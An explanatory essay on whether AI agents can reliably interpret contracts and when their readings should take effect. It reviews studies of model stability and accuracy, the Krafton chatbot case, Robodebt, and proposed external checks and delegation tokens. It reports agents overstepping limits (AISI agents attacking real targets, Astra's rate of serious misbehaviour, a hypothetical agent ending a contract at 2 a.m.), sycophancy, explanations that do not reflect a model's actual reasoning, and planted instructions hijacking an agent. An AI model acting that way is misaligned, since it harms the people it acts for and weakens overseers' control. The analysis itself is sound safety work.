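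The purchasing agent could face the same situation at 2 a.m. If it asks about the three-year contract and receives the manager's out-of-office message, it has learned only that she is away. The case is harder if the firm's standing reply is "use your best judgement", because the firm chose those words. The agent might reasonably read them as permission to pick between the three contracts, but not to exceed $50,000.

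### The view that tests and permissions are to blame

Some people think these incidents reveal more about careless testing than about AI agents. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access. With the hacking filters also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. The agents had also been told to break into something, an instruction few businesses would give.

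The organisations involved partly agree. AISI accepts that its own choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from testing and training, and found no other incident as severe as the four it has disclosed.

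This view is probably right about break-ins, but agents also overreach in tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. It flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or about one task in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI calls this rate very low and warns that it does not directly measure what happens outside the company. But at that rate, a firm whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a month could still expect an occasional serious incident, and the damage at PocketOS came from a single one.

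Better permissions would have prevented most of the damage described above, so permissions are the most urgent thing for a firm to fix. Restricting them helps less when the agent needs them to do its job. A developer can cut a hacking exercise off from the internet, but a purchasing agent has to reach sellers and accept their offers. A system that lets it sign the one-year contract for $20,000 will usually also let it sign the three-year contract for $48,000, so the choice between them depends only on how the agent interprets "best terms".

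## How reliably AI models interpret contracts

A purchasing agent has to read contracts as well as instructions. Suppose the firm chose the one-year contract, and in March the software stops working for two full working days. The contract lets either side end it early for "material breach" but doesn't define the term. If the outage qualifies, the firm may leave and stop paying, but if it doesn't, sending a termination notice could put the firm itself in breach.

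### What interpretation involves

Courts usually start with the ordinary meaning of the words, which is how a competent speaker would understand them. "Material" means something like "important", but that meaning alone does not determine whether two days without a tool is material. Losing a tool that 100 people use sounds important, yet two days are less than 1% of a working year.

US courts generally try to find out what the parties intended when they made the contract, and the parties' emails may help. If the firm had asked for a right to leave after any one-day outage and the seller had refused, the firm would find it harder to argue that two days are enough. Courts differ on how readily they look at such evidence when the written words seem clear.

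Context includes the rest of the contract. A table of price reductions for outages of up to five days would suggest that a short outage entitles the customer to a lower price but not to end the contract. It would also matter if the customer had accepted such a reduction last year (a course of dealing), or if software buyers generally do so (a trade usage).

Contracts sometimes have gaps. This one does not specify whether the seller gets time to repair a fault before the firm may leave the contract. A US court can supply a term reasonable in the circumstances. Under a traditional English test, the court imagines a bystander suggesting the term during the negotiations and considers whether both sides would have replied, "Oh, of course!"

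Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, point out that parties may leave a gap in a contract because they disagreed, thought the point not worth writing down, or never considered it. If they disagreed, they had no shared intention for a judge or a model to recover.

### Finding a clause is a different task

Much of what people now ask AI models to do with contracts is simpler than interpreting them. A model can find the termination clause, copy out the notice period and summarise both, and anyone can check the result against the contract. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests a harder skill of the same kind by asking models to spot ten types of contradiction that researchers planted in contracts. A model can correctly flag that one clause requires 30 days' notice and another requires 60 without working out which period binds the parties.

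Applying a contract to facts comes closer to interpretation. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) gave three models 58 scenarios and several insurance contracts. For each scenario and contract, a model had to decide whether the contract covered the event, excluded it or did not apply to it, and quote a supporting clause. The models mostly understood the terms, and the three gave three different answers in only 1% of cases. They typically confused events that a contract excluded with events that it did not address. A model can quote the right clause and still draw the wrong conclusion, so good summaries are weak evidence that the purchasing agent will interpret "material" correctly.

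### The case for asking a model

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the American law professors Arbel and Hoffman gave language models the actual agreements from well-known contract cases. They argued that models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words in context, measure how ambiguous a phrase is, fill gaps in a contract, and estimate how much a piece of outside evidence, such as an email, should change the reading.

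The same year, Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, tried the idea in two concurrences, which are separate opinions that agree with the court's result but do not bind later courts. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* concerned whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance. Newsom asked a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of the word. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reasoning that models learn from text ranging from novels to "gossip rags and comment threads", so they can predict how ordinary people use words.

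In *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether threatening someone with a gun restrains them, Newsom asked what "physically restrained" means. This time he made the more modest claim that models might play "a valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists several dangers he discussed, including invented answers, lawyers who rework a prompt until they get the reply they want, and litigants who tamper with the text used to train models.

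*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that Newsom's question assumes one correct answer. If ordinary speakers disagree over whether a trampoline is landscaping, a single fluent definition hides the disagreement. Newsom also asked about a word in isolation, while the firm needs to know what "material" means in a contract that may contain a table of price reductions.

### Accuracy, stability and calibration

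People who call a model "reliable" may mean any of three things.

| Measure | What it measures | How a model can do well on it and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answer is right, judged against a yardstick such as a court's decision | It may change its answer when someone rewords the question |
| Stability | How often the answer stays the same when the wording changes but the question does not | It may give the same wrong answer every time |
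| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right | It may be so unsure of everything that it helps nobody |

Suppose a model answers "material breach" to 70 of 100 neutral rewordings of the question about the outage. Two wordings chosen independently at random will both get that answer 49% of the time (0.7²) and both get the opposite answer 9% of the time (0.3²), so the answers will agree 58% of the time. If the firm and the seller each asked the same model a neutrally worded question, they would therefore get conflicting answers 42% of the time.

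The firm could get more consistent answers by asking the question in 11 random rewordings and taking the majority answer. The result would be "material breach" about 92% of the time, and two such votes would agree about 86% of the time. But voting reduces accuracy if the model's more common answer is wrong. If the outage was not a material breach, a single question would give the right answer 30% of the time, and the vote only 8%.

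The 70 shows how the model responds to phrasing, not that the firm has a 70% chance of winning in court. Someone could treat it as a probability only after checking many disputes and finding that readings with 70% support were right about 70% of the time.

### Experiments on older models

Jonathan Choi took five contract questions from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article and had a model write 2,000 rewordings of each. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that several models' answers depended considerably on the wording. Brandon Waldon and colleagues began with Newsom's two questions and reversed the answers with small edits. They were trying to make the models fail, so their result shows what a motivated lawyer could do, but not how often an innocent rewording would change the answer. Choi's rewordings were not designed to make the models fail, but some changed more than the phrasing.

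Purushothama and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly, giving 15 models 138 short insurance disputes with nine versions of each question. One version was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others reversed the options, added a "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

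That figure makes the models look worse than they were. One version of the question asks whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered, a wording that is hard for people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. But the models were unanimous in only 33% of cases even when the researchers left out the four most troublesome versions.

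The team also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had answered the same questions. Several models' answers barely changed with the facts, and three models gave the same answer in all 138 disputes. GPT-4 did best. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for a rule that always answers "covered". Good calibration alone would not show that a model can tell disputes apart, because a model that always answered "61% likely to be covered" would be perfectly calibrated. In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought the claim was covered.

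Eric Martínez found nearly the same figure in a separate study but drew the opposite conclusion. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from past US cases, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. He thought this respectable because courts matched the lay consensus no more often. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and does not indicate when. Martínez's comparison with courts is the fairer one for a judge who wants a second opinion, but an error rate of one in five or six is too high for an agent that may end a contract at 2 a.m., however courts perform.

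Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models by asking each of 500 difficult questions 20 times. Claude 3.5 favoured different parties on different runs for 10.6% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 did so for 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. By that measure, a model that favours the same side 95% of the time would be unstable on about 64% of such questions, so Gemini may have answered many of its unstable questions fairly consistently.

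All these models are now old. Purushothama and colleagues chose models trained on large amounts of text and little else, to test Newsom's belief that such training was enough. Their results are strong evidence against that belief but weaker evidence about the products lawyers and companies use today.

### A test with hidden clauses

Accuracy is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as the right reading. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argued that no experiment could settle the matter because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

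Arbel and Hoffman responded in their 2026 study by writing test questions that had a right answer. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would resolve. Readers saw the rest of the contract and picked one of four outcomes. The first test used a rapper's booking agreement, an injured worker's fee agreement with his lawyers, and a supply contract for plastic bottles.

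The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, more than double the 25% expected from guessing, and the 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 88%. Opus 4.6 scored highest, with no mistakes, and GLM 5.1 scored lowest, at 70%.

These figures do not show that models interpret contracts better than lawyers. The lawyers were volunteers working through a long online survey, and their lead over the lay readers was not statistically significant. Some of the hidden answers could also be partly inferred from other parts of the contract. Under another section of the rapper's agreement, a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, so a patient reader could work out much of the answer. Finding that section is useful, but it is closer to searching than to deciding what "material" means.

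#### How much comes from the contract

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about what such contracts provide, and one-third from the particular text. When they withheld the contract and gave the models only its title and the dispute, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%, still far above chance. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, because the models often gave the same answers as before.

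A larger test on 119 recent contracts, mostly from 2026, produced a similar average of 87%. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because the parties had filed 112 of them after the training of at least two of the models ended. The models were right about 98% of promissory notes, which follow standard forms, but only 61% of clauses on who compensates whom for losses. They recovered 93.6% of clauses that followed the usual legal or market rule and 59.8% of those that reversed it. (An AI model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the exact split is uncertain.)

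The purchasing agent will therefore probably interpret a seller's standard contract more reliably than one the firm negotiated. Suppose the firm paid extra for software that must never fail during a product launch, and the contract reflects this only in its price and its list of launch dates. A model that expects ordinary software terms may conclude that a two-day outage warrants only a small refund.

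#### Stable answers that are wrong

The models' answers about the price in the bottle contract were consistent but wrong, so a test of consistency alone would have scored them highly. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current market price or the cost of materials and storage for unwanted bottles. In 84 runs, a model worked out that the buyer had to pay and then answered a question about the price. No model chose the right answer, and in 81 of those runs the model chose the price listed at the start of the contract.

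Agreement between models is a better signal, though an imperfect one. All six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts and gave the same wrong answer on two, so when they agreed, they were right 98% of the time. On the other 30 contracts, the reported totals imply that each model was right only about 57% of the time. A firm that consulted several models could treat disagreement as a reason to call a lawyer. But both unanimous errors involved clauses that reversed the usual rule, and the models' mistakes tended to coincide, so agreement among six models is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent reviewers would be.

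### Which older findings still hold

The best evidence on how newer models handle rewording is a 2026 follow-up by Dawson Petersen and colleagues. They tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on fewer rewordings of similar insurance questions and collected new human answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5's answers were fairly stable across rewordings when it reasoned first, but they still did not match people's answers well. Better models may have improved more in consistency than in accuracy.

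No one appears to have published a repeat of Choi's 2,000 rewordings, or of the 20 identical runs by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, on models from 2026. Arbel and Hoffman did test one kind of rewording on such models. For disputes under 145 agreements, they asked once whether one party should win and once whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. That is much better than the 58% in the outage example, but in roughly one dispute in seven the result still depended on which party the question named.

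Calibration remains the least studied of the three measures. Arbel and Hoffman imagine a lawyer telling a court that a model gives one reading a probability of 87%. Their experiments score answers as right or wrong, so they cannot show whether such a probability is accurate. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, notes a related weakness in earlier comparisons of models with people. Researchers mostly checked whether the answers of both moved in the same direction when the facts changed, not whether a model's "4" on a scale meant the same as a person's.

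### How often people disagree

A firm that does not trust a model will usually ask a person, but people also disagree a great deal. When lay readers interpreted the fee agreement, 71.1% chose the right one of four outcomes. Two readers picked at random would have agreed between 53% and 59% of the time, depending on how the wrong answers were divided among the other three outcomes. The two runs in the outage example agreed about as often.

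Irrelevant details can sway judges too. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who gave US federal judges the same case file but varied who the defendant was. This legally irrelevant change moved the rate at which the judges upheld the decision by 45 percentage points. The case did not concern a contract, but nothing suggests that judges are less susceptible when they interpret contracts.

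These studies compare different people, while the tests of stability compare a model with itself. There seems to be little data on how often the same lawyer would change her mind if a client rephrased the question. A client can tolerate disagreement among lawyers, because he can choose one and rely on her to keep to her view. It is harder to rely on an adviser whose view depends on the order in which the options are presented.

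As a group, models disagree too little. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less and leaned further towards governments and corporations. If one judge misreads a common clause, another may still read it correctly, but thousands of companies using similar models may all misread it in the same way. That risk may be greater for a consumer in dispute with a company than for a firm in dispute with its seller.

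### An agent reads for its own side

The purchasing agent works for the firm, which wants to end the contract. If the manager asks, "Can we get out of this contract because of the outage?", her question shows which answer she hopes for. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models tend to trust false information that looks authoritative, and that larger models do so more. A note in the firm's files saying "Legal has confirmed this is a material breach" might therefore sway the agent even if no lawyer had looked at the contract.

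One reply is that human lawyers are partisan too. A lawyer who writes to the seller will present the outage as a disaster, and nobody expects otherwise. The seller's lawyer will answer her, and a judge can decide between them.

But before a good lawyer argues for her client, she tells him privately if his case is weak, partly because he may sue her if he relies on a careless opinion and loses. An agent that reads the contract and immediately sends a notice of termination acts on a reading that favors its own side before anyone has challenged it. The comparison between an agent and a lawyer is sound when the agent drafts an argument, but much weaker when the agent decides whether the firm may terminate the contract.

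An AI agent is easier to test for bias than a lawyer is. A firm can give the agent the contract without revealing which side the firm is on, or ask the question once on behalf of each party and rely on the answer only if both answers agree. Comparing the answers would catch interpretations that depend on which party is asking, but not an error that appears in both.

Reading the agent's explanation is a less dependable check. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) altered the authorities that models cited to see whether their legal conclusions depended on them. Models cited an authority more often than they relied on it, and a model trained for legal reasoning did no better than general ones. The models were small, so the result may not hold for the best current systems. The firm can run a similar test. If the agent says it considers the outage minor because of the table of price reductions, the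 manager can delete the table from a copy of the contract and ask again. If neither the answer nor the agent's confidence changes, the table was probably not the reason.

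## Whether a machine's reading of a contract should take effect at once

The manager can check her agent's reading of a contract only if the agent waits for her. Suppose the one-year contract lets the firm leave after a "material failure of service", and the software goes down for nine hours. At 2 a.m. the purchasing agent decides that nine hours is enough and emails the seller a notice of termination.

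The case for letting a machine's reading of a contract take effect at once depends on whether the machine is acting for one party or as a judge or arbitrator. An agent acting for a firm gives the firm's own reading, which does not bind the other party, whereas a judge's or arbitrator's reading binds both.

### A party acts on its own reading at its own risk

If the agent is right, the contract ends and the firm stops paying. If it is wrong, the seller can ignore the notice and keep charging, or treat the notice as a refusal to perform, end the contract and claim damages. A court hearing the dispute will decide for itself what "material" means, however confident the agent was.

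Some contracts give one party's view more weight. If the clause read "a failure that the customer reasonably considers material", the court would ask whether the firm's view was reasonable, not whether it was correct. A firm that wants its agent to act on the agent's reading of a contract could negotiate for such wording, though the seller might ask for a higher price.

The manager may be able to undo a mistaken notice. US law generally lets a party withdraw a refusal to perform until the other side has relied on it or said it considers the contract over. She has a good chance if the email is still unread at nine, but a much worse one if the seller's software processed the notice at 2:01 and closed all 100 accounts.

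Acting at 2 a.m. gains the firm very little. The contract costs $20,000 a year, or about $2.28 an hour, so waiting seven hours for the manager would cost about $16. Waiting would matter more if the contract set a short deadline for giving notice. Without such a deadline, the agent could tell the seller that the firm considers the outage serious and reserves its rights, which makes it harder for the seller to argue later that the firm accepted the outage.

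### Krafton and the chatbot

In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million. It also promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million if the studio's revenue passed a target. Under the contract, the studio's two founders and Ted Gill, who later became its chief executive, stayed in control. Krafton could dismiss them only for "Cause", such as a felony, gross misconduct or intentional dishonesty.

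In May 2025 Krafton's forecasts showed that the studio's next game would probably trigger an earnout payment of $191.8 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover", according to the judge's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026). A senior colleague warned him that dismissing the three men for cause would not remove the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel".

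He kept asking the chatbot for advice, and over the next month he "followed most of" its recommendations, in the court's words as quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird. Krafton cut off the studio's access to its own publishing platform so that the studio could not release the game. It also dismissed all three leaders, claiming the game was not ready. At trial, Krafton dropped that reason and offered new ones, which Will rejected as pretexts.

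On 16 March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Krafton had breached the contract. It reinstated Gill and extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for his removal, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026) explains. The court has not yet decided whether Krafton owes damages.

The chatbot's first answer about the contract was sound and matched the colleague's warning. The trouble began when Kim stopped asking whether he could avoid the payment and started asking how. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) describes an attempt to "engineer" a way out of the obligation. Speed was not the cause, since a human made every decision and had a month to reconsider. The case is therefore good evidence that a human decision-maker is little protection when that person wants a particular answer, though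 it is weak evidence that models misread contracts.

The chat records also became evidence against Krafton, as a purchasing agent's log could against the firm.

Krafton's reading of the contract was not legally binding, but it kept Gill out of his job for more than eight months because Krafton controlled the company. A seller that hosts software has a similar power. If its program determines that 120 people are using a customer's 100 licences, it can cut everyone off in seconds. The customer may later win in court, but its staff would be without the software in the meantime.

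### Checking the terms before the act

The firm and the seller could agree in advance on how software will apply their contract. In their November 2026 paper, Blycha and colleagues propose a system for this, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would check each legally significant act just before the agent performs it.

The firm first registers its agent. The entry links the software to an identified legal person, here the firm, which is responsible for what the agent does. Anyone can see that the entry exists and that nobody has revoked it, but only the registrar holds the firm's name.

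The firm and the seller then sign a contract that can pair a clause in ordinary language with code. The code need not restate the words. In one of the paper's examples, the words require an agent to act "as a good agent", while the code makes it call in five times a day for instructions on buying cinema tickets and bars any purchase if nobody answers. The parties therefore don't have to turn a vague standard into a formula, which is where many attempts to write contracts as code have failed. In the outage example, they could keep "material failure of service" and add code that lets the agent send a notice only after eight continuous hours of downtime.

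Blycha and colleagues call this kind of code a deterministic clause, and anyone can rerun it later to check the result. A semantic clause needs an evaluator to judge it against its ordinary meaning. The contract names the evaluator in advance, which may be a person, a particular AI model or a combination. By default, the evaluator's opinion is advisory.

A program outside the AI model then applies the clauses and returns one of four verdicts.

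| Verdict | Effect | Outage example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent may act | The log shows nine hours of downtime, and the code requires eight |
| Deny | The program blocks the act | The log shows six hours |
| Escalate | A named person decides | The outage passes the eight-hour test, but the evaluator doubts that it was material because most of it fell at night |
| Forward | A central system decides, because the local program lacks some information | The contract counts downtime over a whole quarter, and only the central record has the total |

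A machine-learning component can make the result stricter, but cannot turn a refusal into permission.

#### A verdict is not a ruling

The verdict controls what the agent can do but does not settle what the contract means. If the dispute reaches a court, the ordinary language prevails unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The agent could therefore receive an "allow", send the notice and still put the firm in breach.

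The paper also treats approved code as an agreed term of the contract, so the firm could argue that the seller, by approving the code, accepted that eight hours is enough. The seller would reply that eight hours was only the minimum wait before the agent could send anything. The parties can avoid this dispute if they think to write down which they mean.

Each side's program normally records its own verdict, and the system compares the two afterwards. The comparison would show at 2:01 that the seller's program had reached a different verdict, after the notice had already been sent. The parties can instead require both programs to approve an act before it goes ahead. That works well for a large payment, but it would be a strange way to handle termination, because the seller would gain a veto over a right that the firm is supposed to exercise alone.

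The architecture can also check an act against the legislation in force that day. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that this check is fully automatic only where someone has already turned the legislation into code. Most such coding is still at the pilot stage and covers prescriptive rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. An evaluator or a responsible person has to deal with the rest.

#### Limits and testing

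Blycha and colleagues admit that the system is only as good as the drafting, and that poor drafting could do more harm than good. The system can do little about agents whose owners never register them, beyond letting registered parties refuse to deal with them. It also cannot make the person who receives an escalated decision think before approving it. Blycha and colleagues describe their claims that the system prevents certain failures "by construction" as design claims that still need a formal specification.

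The architecture is still a proposal. A simulation is comparing agents that use it with agents under existing controls, but Blycha and colleagues report no results yet. The University of Western Australia's *Project launch* (2026) lists the companies Nooriam and LexChip among the partners in that work. Most of the paper's authors work for Nooriam, and both companies have applied for patents on the architecture, so independent replication would be valuable.

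The closest evidence comes from two Australian studies that Blycha and colleagues cite. Researchers put a fixed layer of rules around AI models that answered public-service questions. In the first study, the layer improved all four models over about 12,600 scored responses. In the second, one version of the layer presented every approved source as authoritative, which made models easier to mislead with instructions planted in those sources until the researchers added another check. These systems only gave advice, and the first study's recommendations expressly exclude AI agents.

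### Knowing which terms apply

A check before the agent acts achieves little if the agent has read the wrong version of the contract. Websites keep their terms in different places and may replace them without notice. The Legal Context Protocol is an open technical standard meant to solve this narrower problem. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, launched it with David Fisher of Integra Ledger, a blockchain company.

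A seller that uses the protocol publishes its terms at a standard location on its site. The buyer's agent finds them and checks that they are genuine. Software then computes a hash of the text, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a word, and links it to the payment. If the parties later disagree, either can prove which terms applied.

According to the Legal Context Protocol's website, more than twenty other protocols for commerce between agents existed by March 2026. They cover payment, checkout, agent identity and spending limits. None of the seven that the website compares ties the terms to the payment, according to the site. The comparison comes from the protocol's promoters, but the gap is real for any buyer who has to prove what a web page showed months earlier.

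The protocol could prove that the firm's contract says "material failure of service", but it could not establish whether nine hours is material. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* accepts that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. The protocol is far less ambitious than Blycha and colleagues' architecture, and easier to adopt, because a seller can start by publishing one file.

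#### Should companies wait for the courts?

McCormack and David Hoffman, who also co-wrote the hidden-clause tests of AI models, argue that companies should build such legal infrastructure now, and doubt that the market will produce it on its own. If it does not, courts will apply doctrines designed for people, and the results will be expensive, fragmented and hard to predict. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their 2026 paper.

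Speed makes this worse because an agent can repeat one error across thousands or millions of transactions. Consumer Finance Monitor, which interviewed both authors, mentions class actions over such errors and payment systems that cannot reverse a transfer.

Courts have sometimes coped better than this suggests. The tribunal in the Air Canada case, for example, needed only the ordinary law of careless statements. Hoffman himself observes that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, and whether that will be enough is an open question. McCormack's organisation also earns its income from resolving disputes, so it stands to benefit if companies write arbitration into their automated contracts. Still, the case for keeping a reliable record of the terms is strong, because such a record helps whoever decides the dispute.

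### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes designing agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal acts even when their principals ask for them. This safeguard would be part of the agent itself. Blycha and colleagues, who place their safeguard outside the agent, see the two as complementary because a law-following agent would attempt fewer acts that an outside program has to block.

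Such an agent should refuse to falsify the outage log, but it would still have to decide whether nine hours is material, which a duty to obey the law does not settle. It could rarely end a contract if it refused to act whenever the law was unclear, and acting on its best guess would leave the firm facing the same risk as before.

It is also debatable whether a law-following agent should refuse to help with a breach of contract, since breach is not usually a crime. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. On that view, a chatbot could properly help a chief executive compare the cost of performing with the cost of breaching. The Krafton judgment shows the weakness of this calculation, because the court went beyond damages and gave Gill his job back.

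### Machines that decide disputes

An arbitrator's error is harder to correct than a party's. US courts generally will not overturn an award just because the arbitrator misread the contract. A machine that decides disputes therefore needs stronger safeguards than one that advises a single side.

McCormack's association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes in which the parties had agreed to a decision based on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing it. The software's reading has no legal effect until the human arbitrator adopts it.

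This is a sensible place to start, because nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying and the remedy is usually money. The protection from review depends on how carefully the arbitrator does it, and an arbitrator with little time may simply agree with a fluent draft. If arbitrators rarely change the drafts, that could mean the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them. One good test would be to have arbitrators decide some cases without seeing the draft and compare the results.

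The European Union's AI Act makes a distinction similar to the one between parties and adjudicators. It classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It does the same for systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Act permits these systems, but their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

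The Act's preamble adds that AI may support a judge's decision but should not replace it. A preamble creates no duty of its own, but it guides interpretation, and this one would weigh against a system that issued awards with no human involved. This category does not cover the purchasing agent, which reads the contract for the firm and makes no decisions for the seller.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of letting automated legal determinations take effect before anyone checks them. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic, not an AI model.

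A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office held only annual figures, so the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their yearly income was $26,000, so the formula gave them $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when they had earned nothing. They appeared to have hidden $13,000 from the welfare agency. Unless they could produce old payslips, they received a debt notice.

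In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on such averaging was not valid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as automated decision-making that did widespread harm because it lacked adequate legal control. Robodebt also shows a weakness in deterministic clauses. Its formula gave the same result for the same inputs, and anyone could rerun it, but it did not calculate what the statute required. If officials had approved the formula as code under the proposed architecture, the system could have allowed every notice and kept a detailed record of each. A semantic evaluator that compared the formula with the statute might have caught the error, but only if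 officials had chosen to install one.

### Speed and equal treatment against reasons and appeal

Speed is most valuable in disputes that nobody would otherwise resolve. If the seller claims $200 for each of 20 extra users, a lawyer could cost more than the $4,000 in dispute. A ruling within minutes, even an imperfect one, may be better for both companies than months of emails. The benefit is much smaller when a party acts on its own reading, as the $16 saved by the 2 a.m. notice suggests.

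A machine may also treat people more equally. The same model would read the contract for a firm of 100 people and for a multinational, and fatigue would not affect its reading. But because models' answers can change with the wording of a question, a rich litigant could test hundreds of versions of its argument on the same model before filing the best one, which it cannot do with a human judge. Equal treatment also does not help when the rule is wrong, as with Robodebt, which applied one faulty formula to everyone.

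The losing side needs reasons it can challenge. A record that the code required eight hours and the log showed nine explains why the program allowed the notice, but not why eight hours should count as material, which the seller would want to dispute. A model's own explanation is also an unreliable guide to its reasons.

A right of appeal helps only if somebody uses it and the ruling is applied to other cases. Some people challenged their Robodebt notices, and tribunal members ruled against the income averaging behind them as early as 2017. The government kept sending notices to everyone else, and because it did not appeal those rulings, no higher court examined the method. An adjudicator that decides thousands of similar cases should therefore have to reopen all of them when a person finds an error in one.

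Under British construction law, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The loser has to pay at once, but may then ask a court or arbitrator to decide the dispute afresh. An AI ruling on the $4,000 could work the same way. The firm would pay immediately and could get the money back with interest if a person later overturned the ruling, provided the seller was still solvent.

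A machine's reading can reasonably take effect at once when it only moves a sum that the other side can repay, or when it stops the firm's own agent from acting. If it would end a contract or cut off a service, it should wait until someone has had a real chance to contest it, because those effects are harder to reverse. A court cannot give 100 people back the week they spent without software, or restore files that the seller deleted when it closed their accounts. Even a refund can come too late. Many people paid Robodebt claims that they did not owe, and getting the money back years later did not undo the hardship.

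## How the authority of an agent is limited in software

A rule that the purchasing agent must wait before it ends a contract works only if something stops the agent from sending the termination notice early. The firm can put the rule in the agent's instructions, but the model may misread or ignore it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that limits written in plain language are convenient but not reliable enough to use alone.

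The alternative is to enforce limits outside the model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway that every request must pass through before it reaches a marketplace, mailbox or bank. If the gateway blocks an agent from sending email, the agent cannot leak a document by email, even if a planted instruction has taken over its reasoning. Blycha and colleagues also propose an architecture with checks outside the model.

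People still have to choose the limits, because an agent that could set its own limits while working would not be bound by them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable humans must decide in advance which acts need review and which an agent may never perform.

### Proof of whom the agent acts for

A seller that receives an order from software needs to know whose software it is. South and colleagues build on two existing standards. OpenID Connect lets a website confirm who a user is through an outside identity provider, and OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on a person's behalf. Their design uses three tokens, which are small signed files that a program can check:

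- an ID token, which identifies the person
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the software and can describe its abilities and limitations
- a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

The manager signs in with the identity provider, registers the purchasing agent there and signs the delegation token. When the agent contacts a seller, the seller can check the signatures and expiry date before accepting an order.

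Information about an agent's limitations can prevent accidents. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can. The agent can read only text, so it misses a specialist's video assessment. The doctor overlooks a standard warning that the diagnosis did not use all the available information. If the agent's token had described this limitation, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

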